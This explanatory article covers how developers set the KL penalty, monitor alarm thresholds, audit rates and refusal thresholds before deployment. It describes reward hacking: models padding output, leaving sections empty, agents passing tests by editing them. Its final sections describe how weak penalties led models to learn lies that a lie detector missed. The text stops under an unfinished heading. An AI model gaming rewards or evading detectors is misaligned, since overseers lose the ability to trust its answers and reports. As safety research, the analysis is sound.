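# Setting the strength of AI oversight before the conditions of deployment are known

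## What are oversight settings, and why are they fixed before deployment?

An oversight setting is a number that determines how strongly a developer restrains, watches or checks an AI model. Four are common in the training and supervision of language models. The KL coefficient sets the penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model during training. The alarm threshold is the score at which a monitoring system raises an alarm. The audit sampling rate is the share of the model's activity that someone inspects, and the refusal threshold is the level of judged risk above which the system refuses a request. Developers choose at least the initial values of all four before the public uses the model, but the right values depend on who uses it, what they ask for, how often they have harmful intentions and how serious a mistake would be.

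### Training on a stand-in

A language model first learns to predict text and then, in most cases, to follow instructions. Developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want from the model. It often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people tend to prefer. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer instead.

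The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the people who compared the answers. If they favoured long answers, it will score length highly and the model in training will learn to pad. With enough training against the reward model, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists some of the symptoms, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. Developers usually guard against this by keeping the model near its starting point. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from it. The KL coefficient, β, is the weight on that penalty.

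KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With P for the trained model and Q for the reference model, the formula is:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over every possible answer x. Suppose a question has only two answers, yes and no, and the reference model gives each half the time. After training, the model answers yes 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. If training had changed nothing, the divergence would be zero.

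Now suppose the reference model answered yes 99% of the time and training has brought the split to half and half. The shift in percentage points is only a little bigger (49 against 40), but the divergence is 1.614 nats, more than four times as much, because the trained model now often gives an answer that the reference model almost never gave. The penalty is largest when training makes such rare answers common, whether they are good or bad.

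β converts nats into points of reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives 0.05 as the value in open-instruct, a public training codebase; at that rate a drift of 0.368 nats costs about 0.018 points, and at a β of 1 it would cost twenty times as much. Think of a cook who may improve on the house recipes but pays a fine for every departure from them. If the fine is too steep, the food never gets better. If it is too small, a cook who has noticed that diners tip more for salty food will end up serving salt.

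### Watching the model in use

Training does not remove every bad answer, so developers also monitor the finished model. A monitor is a classifier, or another language model, that scores inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs of harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs several classifiers at once, each for one type of violation. When a classifier flags something, the company can add instructions to the model's prompt, stop the response or, in severe cases, close the account, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). AI companies also monitor the agents they use internally, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how monitors check transcripts of this work afterward and human reviewers judge whatever the monitors flag.

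A monitor gives each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. Household smoke alarms pose the same problem, because one sensitive enough to detect a smouldering sofa will also go off over burnt toast. Two rates describe how well a threshold works: the detection rate, which is the share of harmful items the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags. If higher scores mean greater suspicion, lowering the threshold raises both rates.

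To work out how many of the alarms are real, a reviewer needs these two rates and the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful. Base rates can be tiny. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI compares detecting such messages to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

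The word "item" also needs defining. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) considers a harmless task that gives a monitor ten chances to raise an alarm, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the chances are independent, the task has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm. A quoted rate of 5% therefore means little unless the developer states whether it applies to each message, conversation or whole task.

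The audit sampling rate is the share of an AI model's activity that the operator chooses to inspect. A person may do the inspecting, or a monitor that is too expensive to run on everything. Anthropic, for example, has run a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries on only a percentage of Claude's traffic. Inspecting too little can leave a rare kind of misbehaviour unseen for months, while inspecting too much wastes money and reviewers' attention and intrudes on users' privacy.

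The refusal threshold determines how readily an AI system declines requests. A stricter threshold turns away more people with legitimate needs, while a looser one helps the occasional person who intends harm. Developers can also use a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its current Fable models and sends many of the blocked ones to a less capable model. These classifiers determine only some of the refusals, because the model also learns during training what to decline.

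### When each setting is fixed, and what a change costs

| Setting | When developers fix it | Cost of changing it later | Error if too strict | Error if too loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | Training | High: another training run, then a fresh round of tests | The model hardly improves on the reference model | Over-optimisation |
| Alarm threshold | Calibration, between training and launch | Low for the number itself, higher for the labelled data needed to choose a new one | False alarms interrupt users and swamp reviewers | Harmful items pass without a flag |
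| Audit sampling rate | Launch, with revisions in operation | Low: more or fewer staff and computers | Wasted effort and lost privacy | Rare harms stay out of sight |
| Refusal threshold | Partly training, mostly launch | Low for a cut-off score, weeks for retraining a classifier, more for retraining the model | Legitimate users go without help | Dangerous requests get full answers |

Calibration here means choosing the threshold on a set of labelled examples, the calibration data.

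Unlike the KL coefficient, a threshold can be edited in minutes, but learning which way to move it can take much longer. A false alarm annoys a user, who may complain, while a missed harm often goes unnoticed unless an audit happens to cover it. A team that relies on complaints will therefore tend to loosen its settings, whether or not loosening is right. Tightening a threshold later also cannot take back an answer that a dangerous user has already received.

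### The conditions that decide which setting is right

Deployment conditions are the facts about a model's use that make one setting better than another. They have six parts.

- The base rate of harm. It differs between groups of users, so a figure from a company's own staff says little about the open internet.
- The cost of each kind of error. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the views of practitioners at workshops that the US standards agency NIST held. One of them observed that it "changes the stakes" whether the people using a system are children, doctors or carers for the elderly.
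- The shape of the errors in the proxy reward, meaning where the score and the true goal come apart and how quickly. Lambert considers rewards that a program can verify much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and a weaker penalty may be enough for them.
- The input distribution: the mix of topics, languages and styles that users bring. Even two collections of ordinary chat can differ enough to matter. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers set each of their monitors to flag 1% of harmless messages from WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from a similar public set, LMSYS-Chat. Going the other way, thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS-Chat flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat.
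- Whether users adapt. People who want a forbidden answer will rephrase a request until it gets through, and they share the tricks that work, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that making any model fully proof against them is probably impossible.
- Review capacity, the number of alarms that people can judge with care. More alarms do not simply mean more review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among programmers whose coding assistant asks permission before each command: after enough requests they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

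In an invented example, a company tests a model on 500 of its employees, who send 2,000 requests a day. The team picks an alarm threshold with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. That gives about 20 alarms a day, which a reviewer who can judge 200 a day clears in under an hour. Almost nobody in the pilot wants to do harm, so the 10% of harmful requests that the monitor misses do very little damage, and the setting is a good one for the pilot.

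Then the model opens to the public and receives ten million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, which makes 99,990 false alarms. Judging all 100,890 alarms would take about 505 full-time reviewers, who would find one real case in every 112 alarms. The other 100 harmful requests get through each day, some of them from people who tried several wordings first.

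Suppose the company can afford ten reviewers. They can handle 2,000 alarms a day, so the false-alarm rate has to fall below 0.02%, a fiftieth of what it was in the pilot. Raising the alarm threshold enough to achieve this will also make the monitor miss more harmful requests. The pilot could not have shown how many more, because it included almost no harmful requests. The monitor is the same as in the pilot, but the base rate, the input distribution, the harm from a miss, the users' behaviour and the load on reviewers have all changed at once.

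### Why developers commit early

Launching the product, measuring these conditions and then choosing the KL coefficient, β, is close to impossible, because the training run has to end before anyone can use the product. β acts on the model throughout the run, so a different value means a different run, and the tests that the developer carried out on the old model no longer apply to the new one. Developers can try several values on small models or short runs first, which helps, but they are then relying on the results carrying over to the large model.

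Thresholds have a different problem, which is that the data needed to set them do not exist before launch. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for choosing an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee on its error rate. The guarantee depends on labelled examples that come from the same distribution as the deployment data. Developers use public collections, pilots or examples they make up instead.

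Made-up examples tend to be cleaner than real conversations, so a classifier can raise more false alarms in use than in testing. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. In live use it did raise some, flagging conversations about nuclear weapons that turned out to be about events in the Middle East then in the news. A later step that summarised flagged conversations together identified these as harmless, and Anthropic still judged that the classifier worked well.

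Small test sets could not have established such a rate anyway. Certifying with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, by the formula Gao uses. A limit of 1% takes 299 cases, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day at ten million daily requests. One of Gao's own tests had only 23 such cases, too few to certify any threshold even for a limit of 10%. Deployment does not quickly supply the missing cases, because someone has to read real conversations and decide which were harmful. Rao and colleagues cite research that calls labels from deployment "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

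Finally, launches have dates, and delay keeps the model from people who would use it well. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this as the reason the company released the model with almost all biology queries blocked rather than wait "weeks or months" for a finer classifier. Leaving a setting out still fixes its value. A training run without a KL penalty has β set to zero, and a service that inspects nothing has an audit sampling rate of zero.

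## What does the KL coefficient do, and what happens when it is wrong?

The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes a model for drifting from the reference model. We can calculate its effect exactly for small cases, and these calculations show why a developer cannot determine the right value from the training run itself.

### The objective and its solution

Write π₀(x) for the probability that the reference model gives answer x, π(x) for the same probability in the model under training, and r(x) for the proxy reward. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus the fine for drifting:

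J(π) = Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* by Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) sets out the solution, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a compact proof. Write out the divergence and collect the terms under one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(x) · ln[ π(x) / (π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)) ]

The bottom of that fraction is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z = Σ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), fixes this:

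π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

With π\* in place, the objective becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term is the same for every model that training could produce. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. So the best possible model is π\*, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalised.

Z cancels when one compares two answers, x and y. Training multiplies the odds of x against y by exp((r(x) − r(y))/β), so every β points of extra reward multiply the odds by about 2.7. The effect of β therefore depends on the scale of the reward. If one reward model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, β must be twice as large to have the same effect, and a value of 0.05 copied from another project may be far too high or far too low.

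Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. In their illustration, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the solution is exactly the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. The evidence gets double weight at β = 0.5 and half weight at β = 2.

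This reading explains why a penalty can be useful even when the reward is perfect. Without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, so a model asked for a poem would write the same poem every time. But Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers little guidance on choices such as the value of β. A typical reward model's scores are not log-probabilities that an answer is acceptable, so β has no natural default such as 1.

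### One exploit, four settings

Suppose that a reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, perhaps one with impressive but invented references. The reference model gives this exploit answer 1% of the time and an ordinary answer the other 99%. The exploit scores 5 and the ordinary answer 0. After training, the exploit's share is

0.01 · exp(5/β) / (0.01 · exp(5/β) + 0.99)

| β | Odds of the exploit multiplied by | Exploit's share after training | Drift in nats |
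|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 12 | 11% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 148 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

Most of the change happens in a narrow range of β. The exploit reaches half of all answers at β = 1.09, and cutting β from 2 to 0.5 takes it from an occasional answer to nearly all of them. Making the exploit rarer in the reference model lowers this tipping point only slowly, because the tipping point depends on the logarithm of the exploit's rarity. An exploit that started at one in a million answers would still reach half of them at β = 0.36.

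Now suppose the answer scoring 5 is actually better, perhaps because it is a valid proof and the usual attempt contains an error. The table and the training run would look the same, but β = 5 would now be the bad setting, since the model would give the worse answer 97% of the time. Whether β should be high or low depends on the answer's true value, which does not appear in the formula.

In this two-answer case, a middling β is never the best choice. A developer who knew the answer was an exploit would want β as high as possible, and one who knew it was an improvement would want it near zero. Middling values make sense because a single β has to apply to every question in the run. Suppose that on another question the reference model already gives a real improvement 20% of the time, and that this answer scores 3. At β = 2 the improvement rises to 53% while the exploit stays at 11%. At β = 1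 the improvement rises to 83%, but the exploit is at 60%. Here β = 2 looks like a decent compromise, and it works because the improvement was much more common than the exploit under the reference model. The KL penalty relies on the assumption that good answers are generally more common under the reference model than bad answers with high scores.

### Over-optimisation with an artificial judge

Testing that bet on real reward models used to be expensive, because people had to judge the true quality of a great many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for validation, and trained smaller reward models on the rest to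 serve as proxies, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy, recording the proxy and gold scores throughout.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, where the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Under both methods the gold reward rose and later fell as the model went on optimising the proxy. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward R:

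Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constant a gives the size of the early gains, and b gives how quickly the proxy goes wrong. (The original calls them α and β, but that β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/2b for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. The team settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

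Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied β, they found that the gold reward depended only on how far the model had drifted. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance on the same curve, much as stopping early would have. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warned that the result might be sensitive to other training settings.

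If this result holds, the choice of β matters somewhat less. A developer could save copies of the model at intervals during a single run and pick one afterwards, instead of fixing the penalty in advance. But picking the right copy requires a measure of true quality. The experiment had one built in, whereas a developer training on human preferences has only the proxy and whatever new judgements the budget allows. The experiment also did not model the gap between what people label and what they want, and its models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

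*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning version of the curve also fits methods that learn directly from human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Lambert describes β in such methods as directly setting the distance from the reference model, so over-optimisation still results from choosing β badly.

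A more recent update comes closest to a rule for choosing the strength in advance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. They proved that the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the permitted drift in nats, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, σ is the spread of true reward among answers, and p is the fraction of possible answers that suit any one question. Whichever is smaller, the drift or the logarithm of the data, sets the limit. The permitted drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, justifies about 6.2 more nats (the logarithm of 500). If the drift grows faster than that, the extra optimisation goes into the proxy's mistakes.

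Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The best gold reward closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M in every configuration, although the plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several. They selected and reweighted sampled answers rather than training a model, and they leave human preferences to future work. Even if the rule also holds for trained models and human preferences, it gives a distance, and a developer still has to find the β that produces it. The rule also does not account for how much harm a bad answer does to the people who will use the model.

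### When a small drift is no protection

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can stay close to its reference in KL divergence and still go badly wrong. The discussion so far has assumed that it cannot, by treating KL divergence as a fair measure of danger. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They wrote the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error, and asked how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The error is light-tailed if the probability falls at least exponentially, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Losses on financial markets are a familiar heavy-tailed case, where a single day can outweigh years.

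The proof for heavy tails goes roughly like this. Choose some very high reward t, and shift the model so that answers scoring above t come up with probability c/t. Each is worth at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The cost in divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln( 1 / P(U > t) )

where P(U > t) is the probability of such an answer under the reference model. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t. Dividing by t therefore drives the cost to zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c. And c can be as large as one likes.

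If c = 10 and the tail falls as 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the model gives a freak answer 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000 it gives one once in 100,000 answers, and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the tail instead falls exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either value of t.

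If utility is light-tailed, changing so few answers can barely move its average. A developer would see a huge rise in reward and almost no drift, but the model would be no better than the one they started with. Raising β does not help, because when the reward is heavy-tailed, the normalising constant Z from the solution above is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no optimum.

If error and utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, the advice reverses. The true utility of the optimal model then grows without bound as β falls towards zero, so a strong penalty is a mistake. This result depends heavily on independence, however. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only middling answers have any error. Optimizing hard for the proxy then selects middling answers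 whose scores are inflated by error, and the gain in utility disappears.

The same researchers checked two open reward models for heavy tails, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 short texts written by a chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. On random strings of tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked roughly normal, but Starling's results were ambiguous. The researchers then ran an automated search for strings that Starling overrates. The best string it found scored only about 2.6 points above the chat model's usual answers, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Giving that string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.026 and add 13.35 nats of KL divergence. By Gao and colleagues' formula, choosing the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers would add the same amount.

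Those two models were probably safe from this failure, but they are small and old, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Light tails also leave the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured unexplained, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not produce it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors do depend on quality, and that whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer also tends to make the answer worse. If so, β is limiting the harm from a relationship between error and quality that nobody has measured well.

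### Why reasoning models often train with β at zero

A reward with an upper limit prevents the disaster that heavy-tailed rewards can cause. Rewards from a checker that marks a final answer right or wrong have such a limit. Much of the training that teaches models to reason uses these checkers, especially in mathematics, and many developers have dropped the KL penalty for this training.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest argument for dropping the KL penalty. The penalty keeps a model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A rule that compares the final answer with the known solution is just as accurate on unfamiliar text, so the model no longer has that reason to stay close. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run a reference model on every answer. *Magistral* (2025), on the reasoning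 models of the French company Mistral, adds that the model moved substantially away from its starting point even with the penalty, which made the extra computation hard to justify. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that penalising each token of an answer is equivalent to penalising the whole answer, because the divergences at each token add up. A drift of 0.001 nats per token becomes 10 nats over a chain of 10,000 tokens.

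The evidence that dropping the KL penalty improves results is weaker than the popularity of the practice suggests. DAPO's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 50 as the team added its techniques one by one, but the team did not measure the effect of removing the KL term separately. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) tried several forms of the penalty on a model with 7 billion parameters and got the most stable training and the best scores with none. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with β = 0 in the second stage of a run. The penalty pulled the model back until it barely diverged from the reference, and according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's AIME score stopped improving. The same survey lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and also reported substantial gains. *Self-Aligned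 Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty made little difference on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

In other experiments, the penalty helped. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained a model on spatial reasoning questions and found that training collapsed easily without a penalty, but a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. *APO* (2025), which also studied models that handle images, found that the version without a penalty reasoned better for most of the run, then began to forget what it had known and got worse. The version with the penalty improved more slowly but steadily, and did better on general tests throughout. A developer who stopped both runs early and compared only their reasoning scores would have chosen the worse model for general use.

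The spatial-reasoning project also shows that marking answers with a program can be unreliable. The reward covered the answer's format as well as the result, and the model learned to leave its observations section empty. When the team added a reward for length, the model padded its output with extra empty tags.

The formula shows why even a tiny β can matter when the reward is either 1 or 0. At β = 0, any mixture of accepted answers is optimal, including one that only repeats a single trick. As β approaches zero from above, the optimum approaches the reference model with its rejected answers removed and its accepted answers in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a way of selecting one solution among many. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 30% of the time and fools the checker 0.1% of the time. With a tiny positive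 β, the trick makes up about 0.3% of the optimal model's answers, whereas at β = 0 it could make up any share, up to 100%, and the model would still be optimal.

That protection weakens as the problems get harder. If the reference model solves a problem only 0.01% of the time but fools the checker 0.1% of the time, answers that fool the checker make up 91% of those accepted, and the same tiny β leaves that share unchanged. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, so these figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that the case for β = 0 is weakest on problems the model can hardly solve, if the checker accepts any wrong answers.

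Work on mathematics in 2026 still tends to set the KL coefficient to zero. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) set it to 0.0, and *F-GRPO* (2026) drops the KL term by default. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and kept the penalty while the base model was first learning to reason, to stabilise training. They removed it later because it would have restricted further exploration.

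More surprisingly, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also used no KL penalty when training a model to check mathematical proofs, even though the reward came from another language model, which graded each attempt from 0 to 1. Such a grader can be wrong about unfamiliar text, a situation that Liu and colleagues' argument excludes. Results from mathematics also cannot settle the choice for models that act through tools, where a program may check only the end state of a long task. An agent may be able to pass the test by editing it, and in that case a right-or-wrong reward is no more trustworthy than a learned one.

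### How much the exact value matters

When the KL penalty is kept, small changes in its coefficient, β, can have large effects. *PrAg-PO* (2026) raised β to 0.04, once the default in a popular training library. This delayed training collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's proposed method, because the model stayed too close to its starting point to explore. F-GRPO's comparison runs tried 0.001 and 0.01, and the smaller value did better.

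These numbers look oddly small beside the solution worked out earlier. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of that answer by e to the power 1,000, so the KL term should barely restrain the model. Yet Skywork's 0.001 pulled the model all the way back. The likely reason is that GRPO, the algorithm behind most of this work, samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, the reward has no effect and only the KL term acts on the model. For a question that a model solves 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers will be all wrong about 85% of the time. Over a long run, the weak but constant pull of the KL term can therefore outweigh a stronger reward that rarely has any effect.

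The penalty's effect also depends on how the code implements it. Training programs estimate the divergence from samples because they can't compute it over every possible answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual methods by taking two standard estimators and either subtracting each from the reward or adding it to the loss, the quantity that the training algorithm minimises. Both estimators give the right divergence on average, but only one of the four combinations pushes the model in the right direction on average. That combination trained stably, and in the paper's tests, correct versions of the penalty gave better models on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Another combination led to collapse. The version that GRPO made popular is biased, though it was stable in practice.

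Training with the remaining combination was erratic, even though its average push is exactly zero and β should therefore make no difference to it. Shah and colleagues tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Qwen2.5-7B became unstable at 0.1 and 1, while Llama-3.1-8B became unstable at every value except 0.1. A developer who tested only 0.1 on the Llama model would have seen no instability until they switched to Qwen.

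## Can the strength of a penalty decide whether a model learns honesty or evasion?

A badly chosen β usually makes a model somewhat worse at its job. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found a case where β largely decided whether the model told the truth. Their model was mostly truthful under a strong penalty, but under a weak one about nine in ten of its answers were lies that a lie detector missed. β had this effect only when the detector was mediocre, so a developer would have needed to know how good the detector was to choose β well.

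### How the training works

Training on human preferences rewards answers that look right, and a model may find it easier to convince people that it has finished a task than to finish it. Careful checking would expose this, but *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) estimates that examining a single coding transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars. A developer may therefore want to reserve careful checking for suspicious answers.

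Cundy and Gleave call their version of this SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). It starts with a small set of answers reliably labelled as truthful or deceptive. When a language model processes an answer, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The lie detector is a simple statistical classifier that learns to separate lies from truthful answers using the middle layer's activations. It then scores all the other answers. Those above a threshold go to an expensive labeller who recognises lies, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who doesn't and who tends to prefer lies because they sound better. A reward model learns from the resulting preferences, and the language model trains against the reward model with a KL penalty, so the detector affects the language model only through the labels.

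In the experiment, a formula stood in for both labellers. It gave a truthful answer 1 point, a lie that the detector missed 2 points, and a lie that it caught −1. The chance of preferring answer A to answer B was exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)), where A and B are the points. An undetected lie therefore beat the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie did so 12% of the time. (The 2025 paper gives 5% for the second figure, which does not match its own formula.)

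If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average of 2 − 3t points per answer. This is more than the 1 point for honesty only when t is below a third. With a better detector, lying earns more than honesty only if the model has learned which lies the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 invented conversations, so they could be sure which answers were lies. Each conversation gives an AI assistant some background facts, at least one of them awkward, followed by a question and two possible answers. An answer counts as a lie if the background facts directly contradict it. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions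 that usage is up 12%.

Most of the runs used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

### Varying the detector and the penalty

With β fixed at 0.1, Cundy and Gleave varied the detection rate by changing the detector's threshold. A model trained with a detection rate of 95% lied in 8% of its answers, and one trained with a rate of 57% lied in 93%. Most of the change came when the detection rate fell below about 75%, where the share of lies jumped to over 85%. At a detection rate of 70%, lying indiscriminately would score an average of −0.1 points, so these models had learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

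Cundy and Gleave then fixed the detection rate and varied the penalty strength β. At a detection rate of about 68%, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of lies from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. Llama had lied in 22% of its answers before this training, so the strong penalty kept it roughly as honest as it had been. With β below 0.05, the answers were deceptive and increasingly formulaic, and at 0.001 they all followed one template. At a detection rate of about 91%, β made much less difference.

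Both cases used the same detector at different thresholds. It caught 68% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 91% at a rate of 1%. The preference data contained 58,500 pairs of answers, so the looser threshold sent roughly 585 truthful answers to the expensive labeller instead of 59. It also cut undetected lies in the data from about 18,700 to about 5,300. A developer who chose the stricter threshold to save the experts' time would have made the choice of β far more important, perhaps without realising it.

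Many of the evasive models' answers scored below the threshold used in training but well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector it was trained against.

The training algorithm also mattered. The results above come from GRPO, an on-policy method in which the model learns from its own answers. Cundy and Gleave also tried DPO (direct preference optimisation), an off-policy method in which the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. At realistic detection rates, the DPO models lied less than 25% of the time, and their lying rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

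Changing β had no significant effect on the DPO models, which lied in under 10% of their answers even when β was extremely low. However, that test used a detection rate of about 90%, where β had little effect under GRPO too, so it does not establish that DPO would stay honest with both a weak penalty and a poor detector. DPO also tends to produce less capable models than on-policy training.

### Why the two settings interact

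The detector affects the trained model through the reward model. The more lies the detector misses, the more examples the preference data contain of lies that beat the truth, and the more the reward model can learn about what sets those lies apart. In one set of runs, Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact points for each answer. It recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detection rate was 70%, but only about 35% when the rate was 88%. At a given detection rate, this reward model also led to more deception than the ordinary one.

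On-policy training then searches for answers that the reward model overrates. Under GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each question, which gave it eight chances to produce a lie that scored highly. DPO generates no new answers during training and learns from only one pair of answers per question.

The KL penalty limits how far this search can go. Under the formula for the best possible model, a one-point advantage multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000 at β = 0.1 but by only 7.4 at β = 0.5. If undetected lies began as 5% of answers, they would end up as 99.9% at β = 0.1 and 28% at β = 0.5. These figures assume that the reward model identifies every undetected lie. If it identifies few of them, their advantage is smaller, and even a weak penalty may be enough to limit them.

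This account does not fully explain why the share of lies rose from about 25% to about 90% as the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%. The reward model's ability to recognise undetected lies improved much less over that range, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that this improvement alone caused the jump. The exponential in the formula could turn a modest change in reward into a large change in behaviour, but they did not test that explanation.

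### Larger models and a moving penalty

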